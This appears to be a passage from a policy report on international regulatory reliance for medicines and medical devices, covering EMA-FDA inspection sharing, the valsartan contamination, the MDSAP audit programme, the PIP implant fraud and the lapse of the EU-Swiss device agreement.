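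The programme's latest results are mixed. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes a strong commitment to sharing inspection plans but only moderate progress on sharing reports. Only the reports could replace a visit. If participants share mainly their plans, they can avoid arriving in the same week but still have to inspect the factory themselves. Joint inspections also fell by 50% from the previous reporting period. They may always have been few, as in the pilot, so the fall could represent a handful of visits. It also isn't necessarily a loss of efficiency, because a joint inspection occupies two teams where reliance would need one. But working together on inspections is partly how inspectors learn how far to trust foreign colleagues.

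### What sharing missed at a valsartan factory

In 2018 regulators in many countries recalled valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, because some of it contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The first contaminated ingredient came from a factory in Linhai, China, owned by Zhejiang Huahai, which supplied both American and European markets. Several years earlier, the company had switched to a manufacturing process in which a solvent could break down and react with another chemical to form NDMA. The usual purity tests were not designed to find it.

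FDA investigators visited the factory in 2017 and criticised how it handled anomalous test results, but the medicine stayed on the market for another year. Regulators learned about the NDMA in 2018 after the company reported it, and by then patients had been taking contaminated tablets for years.

Sharing inspection reports would probably not have revealed the NDMA. A foreign regulator that read the 2017 findings could have worried about the company's laboratory and perhaps sent its own team. But it would have found nothing in them about NDMA, because nobody was looking for it. The underlying mistake was to approve a new chemical process without recognising what it could produce, and a GMP inspection is poorly suited to correcting that. An inspection by a second regulator would have helped only if its inspectors had asked different questions.

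Cooperation was more useful once the problem was known. Regulators could tell each other which ingredient was affected, test other companies' products and inspect the factory again. On the same day in September 2018, the FDA stopped imports from the site and European authorities declared its valsartan production non-compliant. Afterwards, regulators also had to teach inspectors and reviewers to look for this type of impurity. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA Annual Report of the GMDP IWG 2024*, European inspectors were still working on the lessons six years later.

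The case shows why agreement between regulators can be weak evidence. Regulators that use the same standards and tests can all miss the same fault, so several favourable reports may add little to the first. This weakness exists without reliance, but reliance makes it tempting to count such reports as independent confirmation.

### Fewer visits and safer medicines

A National Academies committee looked for evidence on recognition and reliance agreements around the world, some of them two decades old. Regulators told the committee about benefits, but nobody had quantified them, and the committee had too little data to identify what made an agreement successful. Most agreements did not call for any evaluation of their effects on health. An earlier OECD review had also found much less evidence of public health benefits than of economic ones.

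The committee recommended that regulators agree on indicators when they set up an arrangement. Candidates from its interviews included how many inspections take place in higher-risk areas, how many sites get their first inspection, and how quickly regulators respond to alerts. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than its operational counts. The proposed indicators would be an improvement, but most still measure what inspectors do, and all of them could rise while the quality of medicines stayed the same.

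Data on defective medicines are closer to what matters to patients. The EMA confirmed 164 quality defects among medicines with EU-wide approval in 2021, a peak of 221 in 2024, and 167 in 2025. Recalls stayed between 9 and 11 a year. These figures offer some reassurance that quality did not collapse while reliance grew. They can't show much more, because they don't separate factories by who inspected them and they omit most contaminated or weak medicine that nobody detects.

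The FDA could run a more direct test by inspecting a small random sample of European factories, each soon after a European team had been there. If its investigators regularly found serious problems that the Europeans had missed, the agency would know that skipping its own inspections leaves such problems undetected. European inspectors could do the same in the United States. Both sides would have to agree to this, since the annex treats inspections in each other's territory as exceptional. Ten such inspections a year would use up about a twentieth of the visits that the FDA currently saves.

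## The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Drug regulators rely mostly on one another's government inspectors, while device regulators more often rely on private auditors and so need a way to check them. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly approve private companies, called auditing organizations, to audit device makers. A single audit can serve all five countries. The programme started as a pilot in 2014 and became operational in 2017. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026), a talk by an official of Japan's device regulator, reports that the auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries from January 2018 to May 2025. Senior officials from the five regulators sit on the programme's governing council, which the FDA chairs for the 2026–2027 term, according to *2026 Commences* (Loh,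 2026).

### What each country does with an audit

A successful audit produces a certificate and a report. Canada acts on the certificate, and the other four countries mainly use the report. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes these differences. Canada and Brazil sort devices into four risk classes, with class IV the riskiest.

| Country | Use of the audit | Main limits |
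|---|---|---|
| Canada | A manufacturer needs the certificate to get, keep or amend a licence for class II, III or IV devices | The certificate must cover Canadian requirements |
| United States | The report can replace a routine FDA inspection | The FDA still does its own inspections when it suspects a problem, follows up on violations or reviews the highest-risk devices for approval; it also inspects makers of devices that contain drugs or biological products |
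| Brazil | The report can replace an inspection for the GMP certificate that class III and IV devices need | If a manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection and was denied a certificate, it must first pass a new one |
| Japan | The report can exempt a site from an on-site inspection or replace much of the paperwork | Sites that make devices from human or animal tissue, or radioactive diagnostics, get no exemption |
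| Australia | The report and certificate count as evidence when a manufacturer applies to sell a device | The audit must cover Australian requirements, and other policies may restrict its use |

Canada depends most on the auditors. Health Canada has accepted only MDSAP audits since 2019, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. A private auditing company can therefore keep a manufacturer's devices off the Canadian market, except those in the lowest risk class, by refusing to issue a certificate. Canada comes close to recognizing the auditor's conclusion, whereas the other regulators read the evidence and reach their own.

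In the United States, an audit report has less legal force than an FDA inspection. Auditors must refer to their evidence in the report but don't have to collect it, so the FDA uses the reports only for advisory actions, such as warning letters. To go to court, it has to send its own investigators. A report can also help a manufacturer. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker of the FDA said that the agency can close some warning letters or lift some import bans when an audit shows that the company has corrected general violations.

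The programme gives the FDA far more information about foreign factories than it could gather alone. Lewandowski-Walker reported that 65% of the programme's audits in fiscal year 2025 took place outside the United States, compared with 21% of the FDA's own inspections. Participating manufacturers accounted for 37% of the device entries that importers declared in 2025, and for 59% of those in the highest US risk class.

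### How the regulators check the auditing organizations

Companies that certify management systems generally follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. Regulators considered the existing standards for such companies too generic and too focused on commercial purposes, according to a summary of IMDRF's *Requirements for Medical Device Auditing Organizations for Regulatory Authority Recognition*. They therefore added their own requirements, including rules on auditors' competence and impartiality.

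FDA's *Guidance for regulatory Authority Assessors on the Method of Assessment* (2019) describes how assessors from the regulators check whether an applicant meets these requirements. They first review the application and the applicant's documents, then visit its head office to see whether staff follow the written procedures and have the right skills. They may also visit other offices that do important work, such as choosing audit teams or reviewing reports. For BSI, for example, Health Canada (2026) lists an address in Virginia and a "critical location" in Milton Keynes, England.

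An applicant that passes the head-office assessment may begin to audit manufacturers, but the regulators must watch three of its audits before they recognise it. They choose which audits to watch by considering the risk of the devices, the auditors involved and any known problems at the factory. Beforehand, they receive earlier audit reports and the applicant's reasons for its choice of team and audit length. During the audit, the assessors don't help the auditors or talk to the manufacturer. They give the applicant their findings only after reading its report, so they can compare what the auditors wrote with what happened in the factory. As with the observed inspections that PIC/S uses, this comparison can reveal problems that the auditors overlooked or left out.

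Under IMDRF's *MDSAP Assessment and Decision Process for the Recognition of an Auditing Organization* (2021), assessors grade the applicant's own failings from 1 to 4. A breach of the general standard starts at grade 1, and a breach of the regulators' requirements starts at grade 2. Failings likely to let a manufacturer's faults affect a device's safety or performance get a 3, and evidence of possible fraud gets a 4. A grade below 4 goes up by one if the failing recurs. The applicant has 15 working days to submit a plan for correcting its failings, and for grades 3 and 4 it must later prove that it has carried out the plan.

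Someone who was not on the assessment team has to lead the final review. The five regulators then make a single decision, so an auditing organization can't be recognised for Japan but not for Brazil. According to FDA's *Letter of Recognition* (2024), a template for the letter sent to successful applicants, recognition lasts four years. Assessors return to the head office every year during that time. Thiago Rezende Pereira Cunha of Brazil's regulator told the workshop that surveillance and renewal each include at least one witnessed audit, plus one for each critical location.

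These witnessed audits are a small sample. The programme averaged about 4,200 audits a year from 2018 to May 2025, and in 2025 it had 15 auditing organizations. If the regulators watched two or three audits by each organization every year, they would see about 1% of the total and have only the auditors' reports for the rest.

If an auditing organization no longer meets the requirements, the regulators can restrict the kinds of audit it may do or withdraw its recognition. They can withdraw recognition even over a first finding of grade 2 or 3, if the organization's correction doesn't work and it can't or won't find a better one. Once it receives notice of withdrawal, it may not take on new manufacturers. It must stop all MDSAP audits when the decision takes effect, after any appeal has failed. Its customers can keep selling their devices, but they have to hire another auditing organization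 to stay in the programme.

The regulators do not appear to have publicly withdrawn any auditing organization's recognition. They may have selected good auditors and corrected problems early. But withdrawal would also be disruptive, because each auditing organization is responsible for about 500 sites on average, and the others would have to find enough auditors to take over its sites.

### How the auditors check a manufacturer

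The auditors work in a three-year cycle. They begin with a complete audit, carry out a partial one in each of the next two years, and repeat the complete audit in the third. They normally announce their visits. Most of the requirements come from ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Auditors also check national rules, such as those on reporting injuries to the authorities, but only for the countries where the manufacturer sells its devices.

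All auditing organizations follow the same published sequence of tasks. They examine a company's management, design, purchasing and production, and how it measures and corrects its own performance. They also check that the company has registered its sites and devices with each regulator and that it reports accidents and recalls.

The regulators also control how long an audit takes. Under FDA's *Audit Time Determination Procedure*, the auditing organization multiplies the number of tasks that apply to the manufacturer by a set number of minutes per task. An earlier method used the number of employees, which the FDA did not consider a good measure of risk, according to RAPS's *MDSAP to Continue Past Pilot Phase in 2016*. Under the task-based method, a small company that designs and sterilises an implant may need a longer audit than a large one that packs bandages. A common formula also makes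 it harder for auditing organizations to win customers by offering shorter audits.

Under FDA's *MDSAP Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* (2018), auditors write their reports on a common form and must make an English version available. They must include enough favourable and unfavourable findings, with evidence, to support their conclusions. The regulators recommend the active voice and the first person so that readers know which auditor checked what.

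### How a missed check becomes a grade 5

Many certification schemes divide nonconformities, or failures to meet a requirement, into "major" and "minor". MDSAP uses five grades, which give regulators a more precise idea of how serious a finding is. Under FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), the auditor adds up points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The requirement affects the safety or performance of devices indirectly | 1 |
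| The requirement affects them directly | 3 |
| It is a repeat finding | +1 |
| The company has no documented procedure and also fails to do what the requirement demands | +1 |
| The company released a defective device as a result | +1 |

The starting score depends on which clause of ISO 13485 the company has broken. Clauses on general documentation, management and staff mostly count as indirect, and clauses on design, purchasing and production as direct. A fault often fits more than one clause, and if it could affect safety or performance, auditors have to choose a clause that counts as direct.

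A hypothetical company sterilises catheters with radiation under a standard that requires a dose check every quarter, and auditors find that it has missed the last two. The check is meant to ensure that the devices are sterile, so the guidelines use a missed one as an example of a direct effect, and the finding starts at 3.

A year earlier, the same auditing organization had found a different fault in how the company validated its sterilisation process. Both faults fall under the same subclause, so the new one counts as a repeat and its grade rises to 4. The company also has no written procedure for dose checks, which raises the grade to 5. If it had shipped unsterile catheters too, the points would total 6, but the scale stops at 5. The grade stays the same even if the company corrects the fault the next day.

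A single grade 5 finding triggers an early warning called a 5-day notice. FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) gives the auditing organization five working days from the end of the audit to send the finding to the regulators. The company has 15 calendar days to explain the cause and plan a correction, and 30 days to provide evidence that it has acted. The full audit report is due within 45 days instead of the usual 90. Each regulator then decides what to do. Brazil, for example, may suspend the product or send its own inspectors.

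If the company had had a written procedure for dose checks but ignored it, the finding would have stayed at grade 4. Grade 4 findings require auditors to send a notice only when there are more than two, so the regulators might not have heard about the missed checks for 90 days. Auditors must also send a notice if they see a threat to public health, fraud or counterfeit products, whatever the grades. They might well judge missed sterility checks to be such a threat, but a grade 5 finding requires a notice without that judgement.

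The scoring leaves other decisions to auditors. A missing procedure adds a point but an incomplete one doesn't, and auditors may disagree about how incomplete a procedure can be before it counts as missing. The guidelines are also unclear about which earlier audits count when deciding whether a finding is a repeat. One passage refers to any audit in the previous three years, and another refers to audits by the same auditing organization. Under the second, a manufacturer could avoid the extra point for a repeat finding by changing auditing organizations.

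Points can also make a fault look less serious than it is. A fault with an indirect effect can never score more than 4, even if all three additions apply. This is probably harmless if auditors choose a direct clause when safety is at stake, as the rule requires, but it makes the choice of clause very important. In the guidelines' example from the low end of the scale, a company skipped a yearly check that only its own procedure required. Nothing in the process had changed and there was no apparent safety problem, so the finding starts at 1.

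The form doesn't add the grades up into an overall score, and each regulator decides which grades to act on. South Korea is one of eight affiliates, which can use the audits but don't supervise the auditors. According to Kang-hyun Kim, an official at its drug and device ministry, Korea can replace an on-site audit with a review of an MDSAP report, but it visits the factory if the report contains a grade 5 finding or at least two grade 4 findings. Two grade 4 findings would therefore lead to a Korean visit without triggering a 5-day notice. In 2025 Korea waived 40 initial on-site inspections based on these reports.

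### What the pilot tested

The regulators piloted the programme from January 2014 to December 2016 to find out whether one audit could meet the needs of several countries. According to the FDA, only companies that already audited device makers for Canada could apply to carry out the audits.

The pilot started slowly. The first audit took place in September 2014, according to AFDO (2016), an association of American food and drug officials. RAPS's *Medical Device Audit Program Needs More Industry* reported that by July 2015, only 45 manufacturing sites had asked to take part and auditors had completed about ten audits. In November 2015, Brazil issued its first certificate based on an MDSAP report, and in January 2016, Canada issued its first licence based on an MDSAP certificate. By the end of the pilot, three of the thirteen eligible companies had completed all the steps to recognition.

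FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) compares the results with targets that the regulators had set:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that met the rules on format and content | Over 70% | 88% of 108 sampled |
| Reports that all four regulators who use reports could base decisions on | Over 80% | 59% of 61 sampled |
| Audit tasks that needed correction | Under 5% | No formal requests for changes |
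| Tasks for assessing auditing organizations that needed correction | Under 25% | No formal requests for changes |
| Length of witnessed audits | 100–120% of the calculated time | All 16 within the calculated time, except one that the manufacturer ended early |
| Canadian device licences that the candidate auditors could cover | Over 75% | About 95% of licensed manufacturers |
| Manufacturing sites that applied | About 330 | 161 |

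The 59% figure is the most relevant to reliance, because an audit saves a regulator a visit only if it can use the report, and for 25 of the 61 reports, at least one regulator could not. Individual results were better, with three of the four regulators meeting the target on their own. Many of the inadequate reports became usable after the auditors supplied more information. The regulators responded by making the report form more specific and adding instructions on sterile devices and technical documentation.

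The regulators had originally also aimed to agree with each other about the evidence and grades in at least 80% of the reports they compared. They dropped this target before the pilot ended because they were judging the reports against different national rules. Those differences could reasonably explain different final decisions, but they are a less convincing reason not to compare the evidence behind findings on ISO 13485, because all five countries shared those requirements. Without that comparison, the pilot could not show whether two regulators would agree that the same evidence justified the same grade.

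The targets also didn't include a comparison with government inspections. During the 16 witnessed audits, assessors could catch faults the auditors missed, but no regulator sent its own team to a sample of the other factories to see whether it would find the same problems.

### Growth and the FDA's new device rules

Manufacturers had shown little interest in the pilot, so Canada's decision to make the programme compulsory was crucial. Health Canada published its plan in December 2015, and the number of sites rose from 161 at the end of 2016 to about 3,000 two years later. Health Canada's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2018) states that all manufacturers with Canadian device licences were taking part. Lewandowski-Walker put the number of active sites at 7,646 in March 2026. This growth is weak evidence that manufacturers find the programme worthwhile, because many had to join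 it or leave the Canadian market.

A Japanese survey from 2024 provides better evidence. Ishibashi reported that 85% of respondents had reduced on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. Some of the others may have had few inspections to reduce. A company that sells only in Canada, for example, has no other country's inspections to avoid.

Most device manufacturers registered with the FDA remain outside the programme. About 4,000 of the active sites are registered with the FDA, while MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide* counts 25,530 registered device manufacturing firms in 2025. The guide also reports that Singapore, an observer, intended to apply for full membership in the second half of 2026. It would be the first new full member since Japan joined in 2015.

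On 2 February 2026, the FDA brought its rules closer to those the auditors use. Its new Quality Management System Regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, according to *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* by DNV, one of the auditing organizations. Previously, auditors had to check both the standard and a separate, largely overlapping American regulation. The programme revised its audit instructions the same month. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* warns that audits may be harder for companies that still manage compliance with the standard and with FDA rules separately.

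The change removes some duplication, but auditors still have to check additional American requirements, such as those on reporting injuries and recalls. Regulators can also interpret the same text differently, as drug inspectors still do with their common rules on sterile medicines. However, the new regulation weakens the regulators' stated reason for dropping their test of agreement during the pilot. The FDA and its partners could now compare how they judge findings under ISO 13485 in a sample of reports.

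### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The manufacturer chooses its auditing organization, negotiates the price and pays for the audit. An auditing organization that reports serious faults may therefore lose the customer to a more lenient competitor, which gives it a reason to audit less thoroughly. Even an honest auditor can miss deliberate fraud, as happened with the French breast implant maker PIP.

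An experiment on pollution audits suggests this is a serious problem. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

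The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid. The Gujarat auditors also worked under much weaker supervision than MDSAP auditors do. On the other hand, leniency may be easier to hide in an MDSAP audit, because a judgement that a company handles complaints adequately is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which another person can measure again.

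MDSAP keeps the payment system but tries to limit how much an auditing organization can favor a customer. The manufacturer can choose the auditing organization but, unlike in other certification schemes, cannot object to the individual auditors it sends. The formula for audit time makes it harder to sell a quick audit, and the points system makes it harder to play down a serious finding. Auditing organizations also have to avoid conflicts of interest. UL (2017), for instance, states that it cannot consult for its MDSAP customers, which prevents it from auditing a quality system it helped design.

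The FDA has a procedure for auditing organizations to tell regulators when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, so a manufacturer can't easily hide a failure by switching to another auditing organization. Recognition covers all five countries, so an auditing organization that loses it loses all its MDSAP business. That is a strong incentive to be honest, provided that auditing organizations believe the regulators would withdraw recognition from a large one.

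The main features of the Gujarat reforms that the program lacks are random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and repeat checks on a random sample. A witnessed audit is a weaker test than a repeat check, because the auditors know that regulators are present. The FDA's own inspections of participating factories are more independent, but the FDA often does them because it already suspects a problem, so they can't show how often auditors miss faults at factories that nobody suspects.

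Auditing organizations already submit their reports and grades to the regulators through a shared electronic system, so the regulators could check whether some give fewer high grades than others to similar manufacturers. They could also check whether manufacturers tend to change auditors after a bad result, and whether their grades then improve. Outsiders can't do this, because the regulators don't publish the list of participating manufacturers.

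The auditor's conflict of interest may be greatest when someone else reports a problem. If a whistleblower complains to the FDA about a participating manufacturer, the agency can ask the auditing organization to follow up. The auditors may then have to investigate a paying customer over something they missed. The FDA can still send its own investigators, which is probably the better choice for a serious allegation.

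According to the FDA, regulators cannot require an auditing organization to repeat an inadequate audit. They can refuse to use the report, inspect the factory themselves or ask for a special audit on a particular issue, but they first have to notice a problem. Canada is the most exposed to inadequate audits because it bases its licensing decisions on certificates, which contain far less information than the audit reports.

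## European device certificates, the PIP implant fraud and the lapse of the Swiss agreement

In the EU, a manufacturer cannot sell a pacemaker or a breast implant without a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a member state has designated to certify devices. One certificate lets the manufacturer sell in every member state, so regulators elsewhere in the EU accept the conclusions of a certifier that they neither chose nor supervise. Canada takes less risk under MDSAP because Health Canada helps to select and check the auditing organizations. The European system failed badly in the case of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss device certificates because of a political dispute, although it had found no fault with them.

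### One certificate for the whole market

In Europe, a device manufacturer must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that its device meets the legal requirements, but it doesn't need a regulator's authorisation, as it would for a medicine. Manufacturers of simple products such as tweezers largely do the assessment themselves. For riskier devices, they must hire a notified body, which audits their quality management system and, for the riskiest devices, also reviews the design. National regulators don't repeat this work. They can order a dangerous device off the market, but some patients may already have it implanted by then.

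Manufacturers can choose any notified body whose designation covers their type of device. A survey by Gesundheit Österreich (2026), Austria's public health institute, covered all 53 bodies designated under the current EU rules on devices and diagnostic tests. A company with a doubtful product needs to find only one lenient body among them to get a certificate, however strict the others are.

Notified bodies have a reason to be lenient, since manufacturers pay for their own audits, as they do under MDSAP. The country that designates a notified body also has a weak incentive to be strict. If a small member state supervises its only notified body carelessly, the body may attract customers from all over Europe, which brings in fees and jobs, while nearly all the patients at risk live in other countries. Until 2013, member states designated and supervised their notified bodies without routine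 checks by other countries.

### How PIP's fraud stayed hidden

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used industrial silicone in many of its implants instead of the medical-grade silicone in the approved design. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. The fraud lasted many years. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*, a staff paper on the response to the scandal, gives two reasons why nobody discovered it before 2010: no laboratory tested the implants, and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance.

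The fraud was discovered only after patients were injured. PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often within a short time, which led to an investigation, and in 2010 the French authorities established that the company had used the wrong silicone. The implants were then taken off the EU market. An estimated several hundred thousand women worldwide had received them.

A company that keeps two kinds of silicone can hide one of them for the day if it has notice of an audit. Auditors who then examine the quality system see records the company has prepared for them, which can look sound even if the company is dishonest. A laboratory test of an implant taken from the warehouse would not have depended on PIP's honesty. Better-qualified auditors using the same methods might have done little better than TÜV Rheinland.

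### What the courts required of the certifier

PIP became insolvent, so some patients sought compensation from its certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French findings. She sued TÜV Rheinland in the German courts and lost. According to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*, a German court held that the purpose of a notified body's work was not to protect patients, and that regular, announced inspections were enough as long as nothing suggested improper practices. Schmitt appealed, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's court how to interpret the law on devices.

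In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or manufacturers' business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take steps to ensure that the manufacturer followed the law, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. The court also rejected the German view of whom the system was for. It saw protecting patients as the purpose of the notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages, according to Palmer and Campbell's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

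The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. Other women with PIP implants have won cases against TÜV Rheinland in national courts (Informa Pharma Intelligence, *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case*, 2017). The threat of damages may make notified bodies more careful, but its strength depends on which country's courts hear the case.

A duty to act on evidence also does little against a company that hides it well. Under the rules of the time, a notified body could do everything the law generally required and still miss a fraud for years. Replacing the certifier would not have solved this, because the new one could also have announced its visits.

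### Checking the certifiers and changing the audits

The EU responded by checking notified bodies more closely and changing how they audit. Under a plan for immediate action, member states reviewed whether the bodies that certified high-risk devices were fit to do so, and the European Commission piloted joint audits with teams from several countries. In these joint assessments, outside experts and the national authority that designates a notified body examine it together. The voluntary programme began in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Joint assessments of EU medtech notified bodies showing results*.

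Joint assessments soon became compulsory. By April 2014, member states and the Commission had carried out five compulsory ones, one of which had led to a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*. The sample is small, but it shows that outside assessors were willing to fail a notified body.

The EU device regulation of 2017 made this kind of assessment a permanent part of designation. A company that wants to become a notified body applies to its national authority, which reviews the documents and writes a preliminary report. The Commission passes the report to the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the national device authorities. Within 14 days, the Commission and the MDCG appoint a joint assessment team, normally of three experts, according to the regulation's text in Med Device Guide's *Notified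 bodies*. One expert represents the Commission, and the rest come from member states other than the applicant's. The team visits the applicant with the national authority. That authority decides on the designation, but it has to take account of the MDCG's recommendation.

A joint team returns for a complete re-assessment three years after a notified body's designation takes effect, and every fourth year after that, under MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022). If a body no longer meets the requirements and its member state does nothing, the Commission can now restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

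It is difficult to say how many notified bodies the reforms removed. All of them had to apply again under the 2017 regulation. A weak body could leave by not applying, or apply for fewer types of device, and neither would count as a sanction. The 53 bodies in the Austrian survey have all passed the new procedure, but that number does not show how many of the others would have failed it.

The regulation also requires notified bodies to audit makers of riskier devices without warning at least once every five years, and to test a sample of the devices or of the production process when they do. The Commission had recommended surprise audits in 2013, but Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports that the Schmitt ruling created new doubt about whether notified bodies needed to make them. A fraud like PIP's could still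 go on for several years between surprise audits, but the company would have to hide the wrong silicone every day, which is much harder than hiding it for an audit it expects.

These rules are already under revision. In early December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform meant to simplify device approval, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

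### Why the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates

The 2017 regulation became fully applicable on 26 May 2021, eleven years after the discovery of the PIP fraud. On the same day, the EU stopped recognising Swiss device certificates.

Switzerland is not an EU member, but an agreement signed in 1999 gave its device makers nearly the same access to the EU market as their EU competitors. A Swiss body could certify a hip implant for sale in both Switzerland and the EU. The agreement has separate chapters for 20 product sectors, and each lists the laws the two sides treat as equivalent. The chapter on devices listed the old EU directives, so it needed an update when the new regulation replaced them. Switzerland had already adapted its law to the new EU rules.

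The EU refused to make the update. According to the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), the EU had always told Switzerland that it would not fully update the agreement without a deal on a broader "institutional" treaty, which the two sides had been negotiating since 2014. This treaty would have committed Switzerland to keep adopting new EU law in several areas, including free movement of people and air transport, and created a way to settle disputes. SweCham (2021), a business chamber, lists wage protection, state aid and the rights of EU citizens in Switzerland as the main obstacles. None of these concerns medical devices. The Swiss government ended the negotiations on the day the device chapter lapsed.

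The EU had a reasonable argument for linking the two. The Commission called the dispute a "level playing field issue", since Swiss companies had access to the EU's market while Switzerland had not accepted the procedures that keep the market's rules uniform. Two laws that match today can also diverge if nobody has to update them. But this argument concerns future obligations, and the Commission's notice contains no criticism of Swiss certifiers or the devices they had certified.

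On 30 March 2021 the EU proposed that existing Swiss certificates remain valid until May 2024 at the latest, which suggests that it considered them reliable and was not worried about safety. The two sides did not agree on the proposal in time, so the certificates immediately became invalid in the EU. A legal opinion disputed the EU's right to invalidate them, according to Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *MRA & CH*.

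Which parts of the agreement lapsed, and when, depended on which rules had changed. The chapter on diagnostic tests continued until a new EU regulation on them took effect a year later. The agreement also covers medicines, but the Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes medical devices as currently affected by the refusal to update it. The two sides could therefore continue to recognise each other's work on medicines while refusing to do so for devices such as pacemakers.

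### What the lapse cost

Swiss manufacturers now have to meet the same conditions as those from any other country outside the EU. They need a legal representative in the EU, new labels and, for medium- and high-risk devices, a certificate from a notified body in the EU. Even companies that already had an EU certificate had to appoint a representative.

In 2025 the Swiss device industry's trade association commissioned a survey of its 823 member companies, and 323 replied. The polling institute gfs.bern's report, *Hohe Zustimmung zum Paket EU Schweiz* (2025), found that 60% described the extra work and expense as fairly or very high, and 77% thought the lapse had made Switzerland less competitive as a location for the industry. These are opinions rather than measured costs, and companies hurt by the lapse may have been more likely to reply. The association was also campaigning for a new agreement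 with the EU.

*Swiss medtech firms sounds alarm about domestic industry* (Pfaff, 2026) reports that Swiss device makers consider themselves successful abroad but are struggling at home. The lapse of the agreement probably made exporting to the EU more expensive without preventing it, because a manufacturer can hire a German or Dutch notified body instead of a Swiss one. This may be harder for a small company with a few specialised products, which has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

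Switzerland protected its supply of medical devices by continuing to accept EU certificates, even though the EU no longer accepted Swiss ones. It had little choice because it depended on imports. According to *EU-Switzerland*, a trade news item from 2021, 54% of the devices Switzerland imported came from the EU, while only 5% of the EU's device exports went to Switzerland. Walder Wyss' *Supply of medical devices is guaranteed* (2022) describes this one-sided recognition as ensuring easy access to the Swiss market for EU devices. However, after a transition period, EU manufacturers had to appoint a Swiss representative.

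The more worrying effect for patients is that Switzerland lost its place in the EU's joint market surveillance. Its government says this makes it harder to get the information needed to act quickly on unsafe devices already on sale. Switzerland therefore had to build its own device database. Manufacturers have had to register their devices there since 1 July 2026, with a transition period until the end of the year, according to Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. The dispute has made the regulator's work harder, even though it didn't begin with any doubt about Switzerland's competence.

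### Switzerland turns to American devices

The lapse also strengthened the case for buying devices from elsewhere. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to open the market to devices authorised outside Europe, particularly by the FDA. The government was cautious at first. A working group found differences between the Swiss and American systems, and *The Federal Council defines guidelines for expanding the supply of medical devices* (Swiss Federal Council, 2025) sets out the proposed conditions. Manufacturers would have to meet Swiss requirements, including those on quality management and data protection, and plan how to monitor their devices after sale. They might also have to provide clinical evidence. Private bodies would check all this in a simplified assessment that took account of what the FDA had already done.

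This would be reliance rather than recognition, because someone in Switzerland would still examine each device. The option to ask for clinical evidence matters because the FDA "clears" many devices mainly for being substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It reserves "approval", which requires more evidence, mostly for the riskiest devices.

Trade policy then gave the plan a deadline. The United States had imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in 2025, and a preliminary deal that November cut it to 15%. Reuters' *Swiss to ease recognition of US standards for cars, medical devices* (2026) reports that Switzerland announced further steps in June 2026 to support its commitments under that deal. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026) states that the government intends to make it easier to sell devices that the FDA has cleared or approved, and to change its regulations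 by the third quarter of 2027. The declaration is not legally binding, depends on the United States keeping to the agreed tariffs, and does not mention the conditions from 2025.

The FDA is a highly capable regulator, so accepting its decisions may well be sensible. But the tariffs changed between April 2025 and June 2026, while the FDA's competence did not. If Switzerland now drops the conditions its own experts proposed, it will have extended recognition for political reasons, much as the EU ended it for political reasons in 2021. That would be a more dangerous mistake for patients than the EU's, because accepting a bad certificate can put a defective implant in someone's body, while refusing a sound one mainly costs money and delays access to devices.

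### A new agreement and what it could prevent

The EU and Switzerland finished negotiating a new package of agreements in December 2024 and signed it on 2 March 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved it on 25 November by 584 votes to 13. The upper house of the Swiss parliament has approved most of it with amendments, and the lower house is due to debate it this winter. A referendum is widely expected, and the EU's member states must also approve the package. Until it takes effect, Swiss device makers remain outside the EU's system of mutual recognition.

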